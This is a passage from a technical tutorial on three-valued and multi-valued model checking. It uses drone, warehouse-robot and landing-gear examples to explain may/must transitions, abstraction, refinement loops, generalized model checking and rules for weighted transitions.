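Suppose AX φ is true at s, and take any may successor t′ of t. By condition 3, s has a may successor s′ paired with t′. Then φ is true at s′, and by the induction hypothesis it is also true at t′. Since t′ was arbitrary, AX φ is true at t. If AX φ is false at s, then φ is false at some must successor s′ of s. By condition 2, t has a must successor t′ paired with s′, and by the induction hypothesis φ is also false at t′. The argument for EX is the same with may and must successors exchanged.

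The same steps extend to whole paths when repeated state by state. Condition 3 then gives every may path of the refinement a matching may path in the partial model, so a property that holds on all may paths of the partial model also holds on those of the refinement. Condition 2 gives every must path of the partial model a matching must path in the refinement, which preserves any counterexample or witness on that path.

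Larsen proved the theorem and its converse for one-step operators, assuming that each state has finitely many successors for each action. The converse implies that if one model doesn't refine another, some formula holds in the original and fails in the supposed refinement. Larsen wanted to use such formulas to show designers why an attempted refinement is wrong. If a supplier delivers a drone that gets stuck in the corridor, for example, EX (corridor ∧ EX ¬corridor) is one such formula. It is true at h in the original model, because the drone can certainly enter the corridor and leave it, but false for the supplier's drone.

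When the verdict is unknown, the property may be true in some refinements and false in others, as "always safe" is, but it can also have the same value in all of them. Finding out which is the case, and what to do next, takes further work.

### Grouping positions into cells

May transitions can arise even when the system is fully known. A detailed map of a warehouse floor might distinguish thousands of robot positions, too many to check together with everything else in the model. A program can group the positions into cells and treat each cell as one state. This is called abstraction, and it loses some information.

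In *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan define two kinds of transition between cells. A may transition goes from cell A to cell B if at least one position in A has a move into B. A must transition goes from A to B if every position in A has a move into B, though not necessarily to the same position. A basic statement is true of a cell if it is true at all the cell's positions, false if it is false at all of them, and otherwise unknown.

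If each cell is paired with the positions inside it, the conditions for refinement hold by construction. The detailed map therefore refines the map of cells, and every definite verdict on a cell is correct for every position in it. Wang and Tamai point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Branching Time Abstract-Check-Refine Process* that a checker needs the may transitions to prove properties of all paths and the must transitions to prove properties of some path.

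Suppose a cell W contains two positions. The robot can move only into the east cell from the first position, and only into the north cell from the second.

| Position in W | Move into the east cell | Move into the north cell |
|---|---|---|
| first | yes | no |
| second | no | yes |
| **arrow from W** | may | may |

Each column has one "yes", so W has a may transition to each neighbour and a must transition to neither. EX east is correctly unknown at W, because the answer depends on the position. But "the robot can move to the east or the north cell" is also unknown, although it is true at both positions. The model records each transition separately, so it can't express that one of the two moves is always available. Gazda and Willemse study a richer kind of model in which a must transition leads to a set of states and means that the system can certainly move to some state in the set. With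 a must transition from W to the set containing both neighbours, the statement is true.

The example also shows that a more detailed map can yield fewer certainties. W would have a must transition to the east and north cells if they were a single cell, but it has none to either cell separately. Godefroid and colleagues found the same effect in a one-line program that copies z into x. If a model groups the program's states only by whether y is positive and whether z is negative, it has four cells, each with a must transition to itself. If the model also records whether x is odd, the cell where all three statements hold loses its must transitions. The model doesn't record whether z is odd, so the program may go from that cell to either of two cells. AX (y is positive) stays true in the original cell, because y is positive in both possible next cells, but EX (y is positive) goes from true to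 unknown, even though the program never changes y. Using unions of cells as additional states would restore the lost information, but n statements can produce 2 to the power 2ⁿ such unions.

For programs, an automatic theorem prover can determine which transitions to include. It tests for a may transition by searching the first cell for a state that can move into the second, and for a must transition by searching for a state that can't. With n statements, each list takes at most on the order of 2ⁿ prover calls per cell, so finding the must transitions takes no more work than finding the may transitions, which older tools already computed. If the prover stops without an answer, Godefroid and colleagues assume that the state it was searching for exists, so the doubtful transition goes on the may list but not the must list. This makes the model less precise, but its definite verdicts remain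 correct.

### Two ordinary checks

A yes-or-no model checker can compute the three-valued verdict in two runs. The first step is to rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to basic statements. For example, "not AG safe" becomes EF ¬safe, and the checker treats "¬safe" as a basic statement with its own label.

The pessimistic run counts every unknown label as false. If the rangefinder gives no reading in the corridor, both "safe" and "¬safe" are false there. A ranges over may transitions and E over must transitions, so all uncertainty counts against the formula. The optimistic run counts unknown labels as true, with A ranging over must transitions and E over may transitions. The formula is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic one, and otherwise unknown. Bruns and Godefroid proved that this method gives the right answer for models with unknown labels,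 and Godefroid and colleagues extended it to uncertain transitions.

| Property at h | Pessimistic run | Optimistic run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG safe | fails | passes | unknown |
| EF ¬safe | fails | passes | unknown |
| AX ¬safe | fails | fails | false |
| AG EF corridor | passes | passes | true |

Any formula that passes the pessimistic run also passes the optimistic one, so the optimistic run is needed only if the pessimistic one fails. Together, the two runs take at most about twice as much computation as an ordinary check. Bruns and Godefroid also merged them into a single search that gives each state separate pessimistic and optimistic marks.

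Neither run corresponds to one fixed version of the drone, because each can include an uncertain transition in one part of a formula and leave it out in another. For the contradictory formula "AX safe and EX ¬safe", the optimistic run leaves the gust out when evaluating AX safe and includes it when evaluating EX ¬safe. The formula therefore passes the optimistic run, and the verdict is unknown rather than false, although no drone could satisfy the formula.

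Because A and E need different arrows, Godefroid and colleagues put both sets into one graph and mark each arrow with the quantifier that uses it. Godefroid's overview gives a shorter method that puts only the may transitions in the pessimistic graph and only the must transitions in the optimistic one. This method is correct for formulas whose only quantifier, after the rewriting, is A. For EF ¬safe, however, its pessimistic run would follow the doubtful arrow from h to n and return "true", which is wrong if there is no gust.

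Modellers often give a stopped system's final state an arrow back to itself, but doing this for a state that merely has no must transition, such as the cell W, is a mistake. It would create an endless must path on which the robot never leaves W, so AF east would fail the optimistic run and come out false, even though the robot certainly reaches the east cell from the first position. The checker has to allow must paths to stop, and it cannot count a path that stops as evidence against "eventually".

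The method also works for richer logics. In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) apply it to groups of agents that choose strategies, with may and must lists for actions as well as transitions. They built it into MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. In a scheduling example, the abstraction shrank the models enough to verify cases that current tools could not handle.

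### Common modelling errors

The preservation theorem applies only if the real system refines the model, and a wrong entry in either list can violate that condition.

Observing a move shows that some position in the cell allows it, which justifies a may transition but not necessarily a must transition. Suppose the warehouse logs contain a hundred moves from W into the east cell, all from the first position. If a modeller draws a must transition on this evidence, EX east becomes true throughout W, including the second position, from which the robot can't make the move. If the charger is in the east cell, a planner could then send a robot with a low battery to a place from which it can't recharge directly. To justify a must transition, the modeller needs a test from every position or an argument that covers them all. A single observation is enough only if the state already includes everything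 that matters to the move, such as the robot's load and battery level.

The opposite error is to leave a transition off the may list because nobody has observed it. Two hundred flights without a gust don't show that a gust is impossible. For safety properties, this is probably the more dangerous error. A missing may transition can change "always safe" from unknown to true, whereas an unjustified must transition can at worst change it to false and cause a false alarm. When in doubt, a modeller should therefore put the transition on the may list only, as Godefroid and colleagues do when the theorem prover reaches no answer.

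A must transition requires that the robot can reach the target cell from every position in the source cell. Modellers can also get this test backwards and check whether the robot can arrive at every position in the target cell. *Abstraction for Falsification* has an example with a program that subtracts 3 from x. If x is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and one cell contains all distances above 6, the robot can arrive at any distance in the cell from the distance 3 metres greater, which is also in the cell. But a robot at 7 metres moves to 4 and leaves the cell, so there is no must transition from the cell to itself. The paper defines a separate type of transition for the backward test because it is useful for finding errors.

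If different people maintain the two lists, a must transition might be missing from the may list. Suppose the drone's transition from h to n were only on the must list. AX safe would then be true at h, because the only may successor, c, is safe, and also false, because the must successor, n, is not. No real drone fits such a model, since it would need a transition that the model forbids. With the containment rule, every model has at least one real system that fits it. Without the rule, deciding whether any system fits is EXPTIME-complete, according to *Modal and mixed specifications*, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Checking that every must transition is also on the may list takes a single pass through the lists.

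## Resolving an "unknown" verdict

A three-valued check can return "unknown" because the model lacks the information needed to settle the property, or because the evaluation rules don't preserve information that the model contains. For example, "always safe" is unknown at h because nobody has established whether the gust can occur, and a measurement would settle it. When the evaluation rules cause the "unknown", no measurement is needed because the model already determines the answer.

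### Answers that the rules lose

The property AX safe ∨ EX ¬safe means that all successors are safe or some successor is unsafe. At h both parts are unknown because each depends on the gust, so Kleene's "or" makes the whole property unknown. But the property is true in every refinement, because every successor is safe without the gust, and n is an unsafe successor with it.

The three-valued rules can return "unknown" for a sensible requirement that has a definite answer, not only for one that cannot fail. *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* (Godefroid and Piterman, 2009) gives the example of a three-line program that calls an unknown function f. The first line sets x to 1 and y to 0, the second sets x to 2f(x) and y to f(y), and the third sets x to 1 and y to 0 again. The property is that y is odd after the second line and that x is odd whenever y is.

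| After line | x is odd | y is odd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | false | unknown |
| 3 | true | false |

Both parts of the property are unknown, because both depend on y after the second line. But they can't both be true. If y is odd at that point, x is even at the same moment, so the second part fails. If y is even, the first part fails. The property is false whatever f does, but the three-valued verdict is "unknown".

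The software model checkers SLAM and BLAST can't establish this either. They would instead examine the code of f, if it is available, and add detail to the model. Each added statement can double the model's size, and the process may never end.

### Checking every refinement at once

Bruns and Godefroid proposed a stricter meaning for "unknown". A refinement is complete if it has no unknown labels or doubtful transitions left. Under their "thorough" semantics, a formula is true if all complete refinements satisfy it, false if none does, and unknown only if some do and others don't.

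The underlying problem, generalized model checking, is to decide whether some complete refinement of a partial model satisfies a given formula φ. Solving this problem for φ and then for its negation gives the thorough verdict.

| Can a refinement satisfy φ? | Can a refinement satisfy ¬φ? | Thorough verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | unknown |

For the program, the answer to the first question is no, so the property is false. For AX safe ∨ EX ¬safe at h, the answer to the second is no, so the property is true. "Always safe" stays unknown, and the engineer can now be sure that the gust affects whether it holds.

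If the model is complete, generalized model checking is just model checking. At the other extreme, the model has a single state, a transition back to itself and no known labels. Every Kripke structure refines this model, so the problem becomes satisfiability, which is whether any system makes the formula true. Generalized model checking is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

### The cost of a thorough verdict

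The computation needed to resolve an "unknown" verdict depends on the kind of formula. In branching-time logic (CTL), every temporal operator has its own A or E, as in AG EF corridor. In linear-time logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run, and the system satisfies it if every run does.

| | Ordinary check | Generalized check, in the size of the formula | Generalized check, in the size of the model |
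|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | time proportional to model size × formula size | EXPTIME-complete | quadratic |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete in the formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial, and linear for safety properties |

PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, although the known algorithms can take exponential time. For a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. These results are for models with unknown labels, but Godefroid and Piterman note that they carry over to models with may and must transitions.

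In 2000 Bruns and Godefroid gave a lower complexity for LTL, EXPTIME-complete in the formula and quadratic in the model, but Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof. To see why LTL is harder than it looks, suppose that tests confirm the gust, so that the drone can certainly go from h to either c or n. A warning lamp is on at c and off at n, its state at h is unknown, and the property is that the lamp doesn't change in the next step. The run to c satisfies the property if the lamp is on at h, and the run to n satisfies it if the lamp is off there. Each run can satisfy the property on its own, but the lamp can't be both on and off at h, so no refinement of the model satisfies it.

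An algorithm therefore has to follow all the runs from a state together. Godefroid and Piterman do this with a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads a run and has exactly one possible move at each step. This automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the LTL formula it is built from. The proof from 2000 used a smaller, nondeterministic automaton, which can't track several runs precisely enough. If each run can have a different completion, the problem drops to EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) and takes time linear in the model, but then the lamp property counts as satisfiable.

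These bounds are high, but formulas are usually short and models large, so growth with the model often matters more than growth with the formula. For LTL, an ordinary check is also enough to decide whether all refinements satisfy a formula. The checker lets each unknown label take either value whenever a run visits the state. If every resulting run satisfies the formula, the verdict is true, and the harder half of the computation is unnecessary.

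### When the ordinary rules are enough

For many formulas, such as "always safe", the more computationally demanding check can't improve on the ordinary one. At h, the pessimistic run for "always safe" checks a drone with the gust, and the optimistic run checks a drone without it. Both drones are possible, so if the runs give different results, the "unknown" is genuine. By contrast, the optimistic run for "AX safe and EX ¬safe" matches no single drone.

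Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking vs. Generalized Model Checking*, call a formula self-minimizing if the ordinary rules are as precise as the thorough ones on every model. They show that many temporal formulas of practical interest have this property. Others can be rewritten into equivalent formulas that have it, a step called semantic minimization.

Rewriting the property is enough to settle the program example. The property requires x to be odd whenever y is, so "y is odd after the second line" can become "x and y are both odd after the second line" without changing the property's overall meaning. Since x is even after that line, the new part is false, and an ordinary three-valued check now returns "false" without any information about f.

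*Thorough Checking Revisited* proves that the ordinary and thorough checks agree for all formulas in a particular disjunctive form. A checker can therefore do thorough checking for the whole mu-calculus, a logic that includes CTL and LTL, by rewriting each formula into this form and running the ordinary check. This probably shifts the computation to the rewriting step without reducing it, since the underlying problem is as hard as before.

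It is less clear how often this helps. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2005), in *How Thorough is Thorough Enough?*, point out that an inconclusive ordinary check can trigger unnecessary refinement and produce a larger model than the property needs, but that nobody knew how often the thorough check would prevent this. It is reasonable to run the ordinary check first, try the thorough one if the formula is not self-minimizing, and only then look for more information.

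### The refinement loop

If the verdict is still unknown after a thorough check, the model needs more information. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Find a label or transition that keeps the verdict unknown.
2. Measure it, or split the state it belongs to into more detailed ones.
3. Check the property again, and stop if the verdict is true or false.

Suppose the drone starts in the corridor, at c. The "unknown" verdict for "always safe" can then be traced through h to the doubtful arrow from h to n, which the engineer has to investigate. A test with the ventilation at full power might resolve the doubt. If h groups together hovering positions with different exposure to the gust, splitting h is the better choice.

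Some gaps in a model don't need closing because they can't change the verdict. AG EF corridor was already true with the gust unsettled, so measuring the gust could not change it. When a requirement sets a probability threshold, even a gap that affects some runs may not matter. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) covers simulators with unwritten or untested modules. Suppose a drone must reach its charger with a probability of at least 90%. If the runs that definitely reach it have a total probability of 93%, the requirement holds whatever the unfinished module does. If they have 85% and the runs that definitely fail have 5%, the verdict depends on the remaining 10%, so the module has to be finished or tested.

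In a large model, a program has to find the cause of an unknown verdict. *When Not Losing Is Better than Winning* (Grumberg, Lange and colleagues) treats the check as a game between one player who tries to prove the property and another who tries to refute it. In the drone's game, the refuter wants to move from h to n but can't win with a doubtful arrow, and the prover can't rule the arrow out. The paper uses strategies that avoid losing, even if they don't win, to decide what to refine. For LTL, the tool described in *3vLTL* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2023) builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which a formula is undefined. An engineer could use the automaton to find the runs responsible, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

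Software model checkers such as SLAM and BLAST have long used a similar loop, but as Godefroid and Piterman explain, their loop handles only properties of all paths, and a "false" on the simplified model leads to another round of refinement. The three-valued loop can stop at "false" as well as "true", and it also handles properties such as AG EF corridor.

### When splitting loses a verdict

As with the warehouse cells, splitting a state can turn a definite verdict back into "unknown". Suppose the engineer splits h into two hovering spots, s beside the ventilation shaft and a away from it. Tests show that a strong gust can certainly reach s and can never reach a. The drone can certainly fly to the corridor from either spot. When it returns from the corridor or the wall, it reaches one of the two spots, but the model omits the details that determine which one.

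| From | To s | To a | To c | To n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | – | – | must | must |
| a | – | – | must | – |
| c | may | may | – | – |
| n | may | may | – | – |

The split has resolved "always safe" at s, where it is now false. It is still unknown at a, because the drone might return from the corridor to s, and the next round of the loop would have to examine c. But AG EF corridor, which was true everywhere, is now unknown. The old model had a must transition from n to h. The new one has no must transition out of n, so it no longer guarantees that a drone near the wall can get back to the corridor.

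The repair is a must transition to a set of states, like the one that helped with the warehouse cell W. Here n gets a must transition to {s, a}, because a drone near the wall can certainly move to one of the two spots. The rules for one step become

- EX φ is true at a state if some must transition from it leads to a set where φ is true at every state.
- AX φ is false at a state if some must transition from it leads to a set where φ is false at every state.

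The corridor is certainly reachable from both s and a, so it is now certainly reachable from n, and AG EF corridor is true again.

Onderka and Ratschan (2024) trace the history of this repair in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*. Godefroid and colleagues had recognised that refinement could lose definite verdicts and suggested keeping the old states alongside the new ones. Sharon Shoham and Orna Grumberg showed that this wasn't sufficient, because the refined models still couldn't verify more properties. They introduced must transitions to sets of states for CTL and later extended them to the mu-calculus. Luca de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan proposed an equivalent kind of model. These models make the refinement loop monotone, so it never loses a definite verdict.

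According to Gazda and Willemse, Larsen and Liu Xinxin had used similar transitions earlier for another purpose. Gazda and Willemse also prove that set transitions make models strictly more expressive, in the sense that some collections of complete systems can be described with set transitions but not with ordinary may and must transitions.

### Splitting inputs instead of states

Onderka and Ratschan avoid the problem by splitting a system's inputs instead of its states. Their example is an aircraft's landing-gear controller with three bits of memory, inspired by a bug they found in a real machine-code program. If the power fails in flight while the gear is up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "retract". It then reaches a state from which it cannot extend the gear until somebody switches it off and on. The relevant property is that the gear can be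 extended from every reachable state, which has the same form as AG EF corridor.

A state-based loop starts with one state for all eight bit patterns and splits it by gear position. This split loses the must transition, because one of the "extended" patterns leads only to a "retracted" one. Set transitions repair the loss, but the loop still needs two more rounds of splitting to find the bug.

The input-based method instead simulates the controller from its initial state, with the lever position unknown. If the verdict is unknown, the method splits an input, here the lever position at the first step, and simulates again. Each resulting arrow is certain because the lever can really be in either position, so only labels can be unknown and the model needs no separate may and must lists. With a good choice of input, one refinement finds the bug. Onderka and Ratschan prove that this refinement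 loop never loses a definite verdict and, for finite systems, always ends with the right answer, provided that the refinements meet certain conditions.

They tested their tool, machine-check, on artificial systems with three variables. One stores the highest number received so far. The other two are a copy of an input and a counter, and neither affects anything else. The property they checked is that the highest number can always return to zero, which is true in versions with a working reset and false in the others. They varied the number of bits in each variable and compared three strategies.

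Without abstraction, the running time grew exponentially in every case. Splitting inputs on demand removed the growth caused by the irrelevant input. The counter still slowed the check, and for one version testing stopped at six bits because larger counters took too long. The third strategy also keeps the result of each step imprecise until the property requires precision, which removed the growth caused by the counter too. When the highest number had more bits, however, both refinement strategies were slower than checking without abstraction, since there was nothing irrelevant to leave out.

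The experiment shows that the method can ignore irrelevant detail in systems designed to contain a lot of it. Onderka and Ratschan did not compare it with earlier refinement methods, arguing that the choice of abstraction would dominate the results. The method also needs a complete description of how the system responds to each input. It can recover details that an abstraction left out, but not facts missing from the description, such as whether a gust exists.

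### An abstraction chosen by an expert

Belardinelli and colleagues measured how much a single well-chosen abstraction can save without a refinement loop. In their scheduling example, an arbiter decides which of several processes may use a processor. The property is that two processes never hold the processor at the same time, whatever strategies the arbiter and the processes follow. The abstraction, chosen by an expert, merges all states in which at least one process is waiting.

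| Processes | Original states | Abstract states | Time without abstraction | Time to abstract and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.48 s | 0.11 s |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 3,726 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 7 | over 3 hours | 0.34 s |
| 9 | 2,817 | 12 | over 3 hours | 1,117 s |

The property was true in every abstract model. The ordinary check took about an hour for a model with only 21 states, because there are many more strategies than states. With nine processes, constructing the abstraction took about 97% of the remaining time. The tool has to build the full model first, and with ten processes that model no longer fitted in the computer's 16 GB of memory.

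Belardinelli and colleagues tested how often this grouping gives a definite answer by checking 10,000 randomly generated formulas on the scheduler. The tool returned true or false for 83% of them. The remaining 1,700 or so would need a different grouping, and the tool has no procedure for finding one. The result is encouraging for an abstraction that was not adapted to the formulas, but random formulas may be easier or harder than the requirements engineers write.

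### Planning in a partly known building

A robot can also resolve an unknown by acting. In work on planning for robot teams, Claudio Menghi, Sergio García, Patrizio Pelliccione and Jana Tumova (2018) distinguish definitive plans from possible ones. A definitive plan completes the mission however the unknown parts of the map turn out, while a possible plan completes it only if they turn out favourably. In the simplest case, a definitive plan uses only must transitions, and a possible plan also uses may transitions.

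Suppose a warehouse robot has to reach a storeroom. The direct route is 20 m long, with a door halfway that may be locked. The way round is 60 m long and certainly open. If the robot tries the door and finds it locked, it has to go back 10 m and take the way round, for a total of 80 m. The possible plan therefore risks an extra 20 m for the chance to save 40 m. If the battery lasts only 70 m, the robot should take the definitive route.

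This kind of risk is acceptable because if the door is locked, the robot only loses time and can still reach the storeroom later. Entering an area where people are working can't be undone. It seems sensible to let a planner rely on may transitions for reaching a goal, but to require a definitive guarantee that forbidden events won't happen.

Must transitions to sets are also useful here. Suppose the storeroom has two doors, and the building manager guarantees that exactly one of them is unlocked. A plan to try the nearer door and use the other if it is locked is definitive, even though no fixed route through either door is. A planner with separate may transitions for the two doors would miss this plan.

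The robot adds what it learns to the map, and its teammates can use it too. It removes the may transition for a locked door and adds a must transition for an open one. Both updates assume that doors stay as they are. If people lock and unlock them during the day, a morning observation justifies only a may transition in the afternoon, so the door has to be marked unknown again.

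## Giving uncertain transitions a weight

The may and must lists show which transitions are in doubt, but not how doubtful each one is. A gust that somebody merely worries about and one that an airflow simulation predicts would both be plain may transitions. A transition weight, a value attached to a transition, can distinguish the two cases. Suppose weights run from 0, for a transition that doesn't exist, to 1, for one that certainly does. The drone's three certain transitions then have weight 1, and the engineer gives the gust, the transition from h to n, a weight of 0.3.

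"Safe" can also have degrees. Let its value be 1 at h and c, and 0.2 at n, where the drone has very little clearance. The property to evaluate is AX safe at h, "the drone is safe in every next state". Researchers have defined its value in at least four ways, which differ even on whether a weaker gust makes the verdict better or worse.

### Four rules for "every next state"

"Some next state" causes less trouble. A successor supports EX φ only as far as the transition to it exists and φ holds there, so it contributes the meet of the two values, and EX takes the join of all contributions. With R(s,t) for the weight of the transition from s to t, and φ(t) for the value of φ at t,

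$$EX\varphi(s) = \bigvee_t \big(R(s,t) \wedge \varphi(t)\big).$$

At h, EX ¬safe is 0.3, the lower of the gust's weight and the degree 0.8 to which n is unsafe.

**The implication rule.** Chechik, Devereux and colleagues, in *Efficient Multiple-Valued Model-Checking Using Lattice Representations*, keep the ordinary law that φ holds in every next state exactly when it fails in none. They define AX φ as "not EX not φ", and De Morgan's laws turn this into

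$$AX\varphi(s) = \bigwedge_t \big(\neg R(s,t) \vee \varphi(t)\big).$$

Each transition contributes the higher of two numbers, 1 minus its weight and the value of φ at its target. The arrow to c contributes 1. The gust contributes the higher of 0.7 and 0.2, so AX safe is 0.7. A pair of states with no arrow between them has weight 0 and contributes 1, so it never affects the result.

**The residuum rule.** Fitting's rule also has the form "if the transition exists, φ holds at its target", but it uses a different "if ... then". The residuum a ⇒ b is the greatest value whose meet with a is no higher than b. In a chain it is 1 if a is at most b, and otherwise it is b. The rule is

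$$AX\varphi(s) = \bigwedge_t \big(R(s,t) \Rightarrow \varphi(t)\big).$$

The gust's weight of 0.3 is above 0.2, so the gust contributes 0.2, and that is the verdict.

**The meet rule.** Here a transition contributes the meet of its weight and the value of φ, just as it does for EX:

$$AX\varphi(s) = \bigwedge_{t:\,R(s,t)\in D} \big(R(s,t) \wedge \varphi(t)\big).$$

D is the set of designated weights, those good enough for a transition to count. If every weight above 0 is designated, the drone's verdict is the lowest of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, which is 0.2.

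Jamroga and colleagues trace this behaviour to Konikowska and Penczek, in _Reducing Model Checking from Multi-Valued CTL\* to CTL\*_ and a later paper. Fainekos confirms the attribution and restates the later paper's definition, under which the rule considers only transitions with designated weights. A weak transition therefore lowers the verdict only if its weight is designated. Andrade and Yonezawa (2006), in _Multi-Valued Bounded Model Checking_, describe the designated values as a revision of the original technique.

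**The cutoff rule.** Jamroga and colleagues propose using the weights only to decide which transitions to keep:

$$AX\varphi(s) = \bigwedge_{t:\,R(s,t)\in D} \varphi(t).$$

If the cutoff is 0.3, the gust's weight just meets it and the verdict is 0.2. This rule never combines a weight with a truth value, so the two can come from different lattices. An engineer could grade transitions as "rare", "occasional" and "frequent" while grading clearance in metres. The other rules need a common scale, and it isn't obvious what it means for 0.3 of evidence for a gust to exceed 0.2 of clearance.

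### What the rules do with the drone

| Rule | Gust has weight 0.3 | Gust has weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3, but n is fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| implication | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| residuum | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| meet, all weights above 0 designated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| cutoff at 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

When the weight of the dangerous transition falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the verdict rises under the implication, residuum and cutoff rules but falls under the meet rule.

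The rules also differ in how suddenly the verdict changes as the gust's weight drops from 1 to 0. The implication rule keeps the verdict at 0.2 until the weight reaches 0.8, then raises it steadily to 1. The residuum rule keeps it at 0.2 until the weight reaches 0.2, where it jumps to 1. The cutoff rule has a similar jump just below 0.3. Under the meet rule, the verdict starts falling when the weight goes below 0.2, gets close to 0, and then jumps to 1 when the transition disappears. These jumps are awkward if the weights are estimates. Under the residuum rule, lowering the estimate for the gust from 0.21 to 0.20 raises the verdict from 0.2 to 1.

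It helps to ask what a verdict of at least some value v requires.

| Rule | AX φ is at least v exactly when |
|---|---|
| implication | φ is at least v at the target of every transition heavier than 1 − v |
| residuum | at each target, φ is at least v or at least the transition's weight |
| meet | every designated transition has weight at least v, and φ is at least v at its target |
| cutoff | φ is at least v at the target of every designated transition |

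The implication rule works like a cutoff on transition weights that falls as the verdict rises. A verdict of 0.7 requires checking only transitions heavier than 0.3, but a verdict of 0.9 requires checking all those heavier than 0.1. This seems right for a safety property, since a stronger assurance should take more remote dangers into account.

The 0.7 is 1 minus the weight of the gust and does not depend on the drone's clearance. A drone that is certain to fly to a place where "safe" is 0.7 gets the same verdict, although an engineer should investigate the gust in the first case and move the flight path in the second.

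The rules disagree less if the engineer only needs to know whether the verdict is designated. Fainekos proves that the implication and meet rules then agree, provided that "not" swaps designated and undesignated values, that meets and joins of designated values are designated, and that meets and joins of undesignated values are undesignated. For example, on a scale without 0.5, where every value above 0.5 is designated, a gust of weight 0.3 gives 0.7 under the implication rule and 1 under the meet rule, which leaves the gust out. Both verdicts are designated. For a gust of weight 0.8, both rules give 0.2, which is undesignated. The residuum rule gives 0.2 for both weights, so it differs from the other two at weight 0.3.

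### Why Fitting's rule looks at 0.2

The residuum rule follows from Fitting's panel of experts, though it can look arbitrary on a numerical scale. It coincides with the implication rule if the experts are independent, but the two differ once some experts defer to others. Fitting says that one expert dominates another if the second accepts everything that the first accepts.

Ten experts can represent ten degrees of truth. Expert 1 accepts any statement with a degree of at least 0.1, expert 2 any statement with a degree of at least 0.2, and so on up to expert 10, who accepts only what is completely true. Stricter experts dominate more lenient ones, because a lenient expert accepts everything a stricter one does. Experts 1, 2 and 3 take a gust of weight 0.3 into account, but only experts 1 and 2 accept that the drone is safe at n, so expert 3 rejects AX safe.

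Experts 4 to 10 don't consider the gust, so on their own they would accept AX safe. But expert 3 rejects it, and domination rules out their accepting something that expert 3 rejects. Fitting therefore lets an expert accept "φ in every next state" only if all the experts below also find φ true in every next state they consider. Only experts 1 and 2 meet this condition for AX safe, so its value is 0.2. If the gust has weight 0.1, only expert 1 considers it, and expert 1 accepts the clearance at n as safe. Every expert then accepts AX safe, so its value is 1.

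A drawback is that AX safe and ¬EX ¬safe are no longer equivalent. With Fitting's Heyting negation, "not safe" is 0 at n, because "safe" is not completely false there. EX ¬safe is then 0 at h, so ¬EX ¬safe is 1, although AX safe is only 0.2. An engineer who rewrites "always safe" as "never unsafe" could change the verdict without noticing. Fainekos points out that the meet rule also breaks this equivalence. With a gust of weight 0.1, it gives 0.1 both to "safe in every next state" and to "unsafe in some next state".

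### The objection to the meet rule

The last column of the drone's results illustrates Jamroga and colleagues' objection to the meet rule. If n is fully safe, the drone will certainly be safe after the next step, whether or not there is a gust, but the meet rule still gives 0.3. Jamroga and colleagues require at least that AX φ have the value x whenever φ has the value x at all successors.

I would be unfair to hold only the meet rule to this standard.

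The implication rule gives the wrong answer in an example from Fainekos, where two transitions of weight ½ both lead to states where a statement is definitely false. At least one of the transitions must exist, so AX of that statement should be false, but the rule gives ½ because it treats each transition's uncertainty separately. The same problem arose with warehouse cell W, which has two uncertain exits. The residuum rule can make the opposite error and give too definite an answer. If both exits have weight 0.5 and "safe" has value 0.6 at both targets, it gives 1.

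Requiring every state to have at least one outgoing transition of weight 1 repairs both rules. That transition contributes exactly x, and under these two rules no transition contributes less than x, so the verdict is x. The drone's model meets the condition because the transition from h to c has weight 1. The cutoff rule needs only one designated transition from each state. If a state has none, the meet is over an empty set, so any claim about "every next state" is true there. The weight-1 condition doesn't help the meet rule, which gives 0.3 in a model that satisfies it.

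Jamroga and colleagues connect the meet rule with weights that measure the evidence that a transition exists. This reading doesn't seem to justify the answer of 0.3, because weak evidence for a gust ought to count in favour of safety. A better defence is to read the weight as the quality of a move that the drone may have to make. Suppose a dispatcher can send the drone along any of several listed legs, and the weight measures how reliably the drone can fly each one. It then makes sense to claim that "every leg on the list is flyable and ends somewhere safe", and one unreliable leg makes the claim less true even if that leg ends somewhere safe. The jump to 1 when a leg disappears also makes sense, because removing a poor leg improves the list. But this reading doesn't fit the arrow from h to n, because a gust isn't a move that a dispatcher can assign to the drone.

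The meet rule does even worse when weights record disagreement. In another of Fainekos's examples, two experts model the same system. In expert 1's model, the first state leads only to a state where a statement a is false. In expert 2's model, it leads only to a different state, where expert 2 takes a to be true. AX a is therefore false for expert 1 and true for expert 2, and the implication rule returns this result. The meet rule returns false for both experts, because no expert supports both transitions.

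### With three values, the implication rule is the may/must rule

Another advantage of the implication rule is that it gives the same verdicts as the may and must lists when the scale has only Kleene's three values. As before, must transitions are "true", may-only transitions are "unknown" and missing transitions are "false". The table shows what one transition contributes to AX φ under each rule.

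| Transition | φ at its target | Implication | Residuum | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| must | true | true | true | true |
| must | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| must | false | false | false | false |
| may only | true | true | true | unknown |
| may only | unknown | unknown | true | unknown |
| may only | false | unknown | false | false |
| missing | anything | true | true | left out |

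AX φ is the lowest contribution, so the proof only has to go through the implication column.

- The verdict is true exactly when every contribution is true. A missing transition always contributes true, and any other transition does so only if φ is true at its target. So AX φ is true exactly when φ is true at every may successor.
- The verdict is false exactly when some contribution is false. This happens in one row only, where a must transition leads to a state where φ is false.
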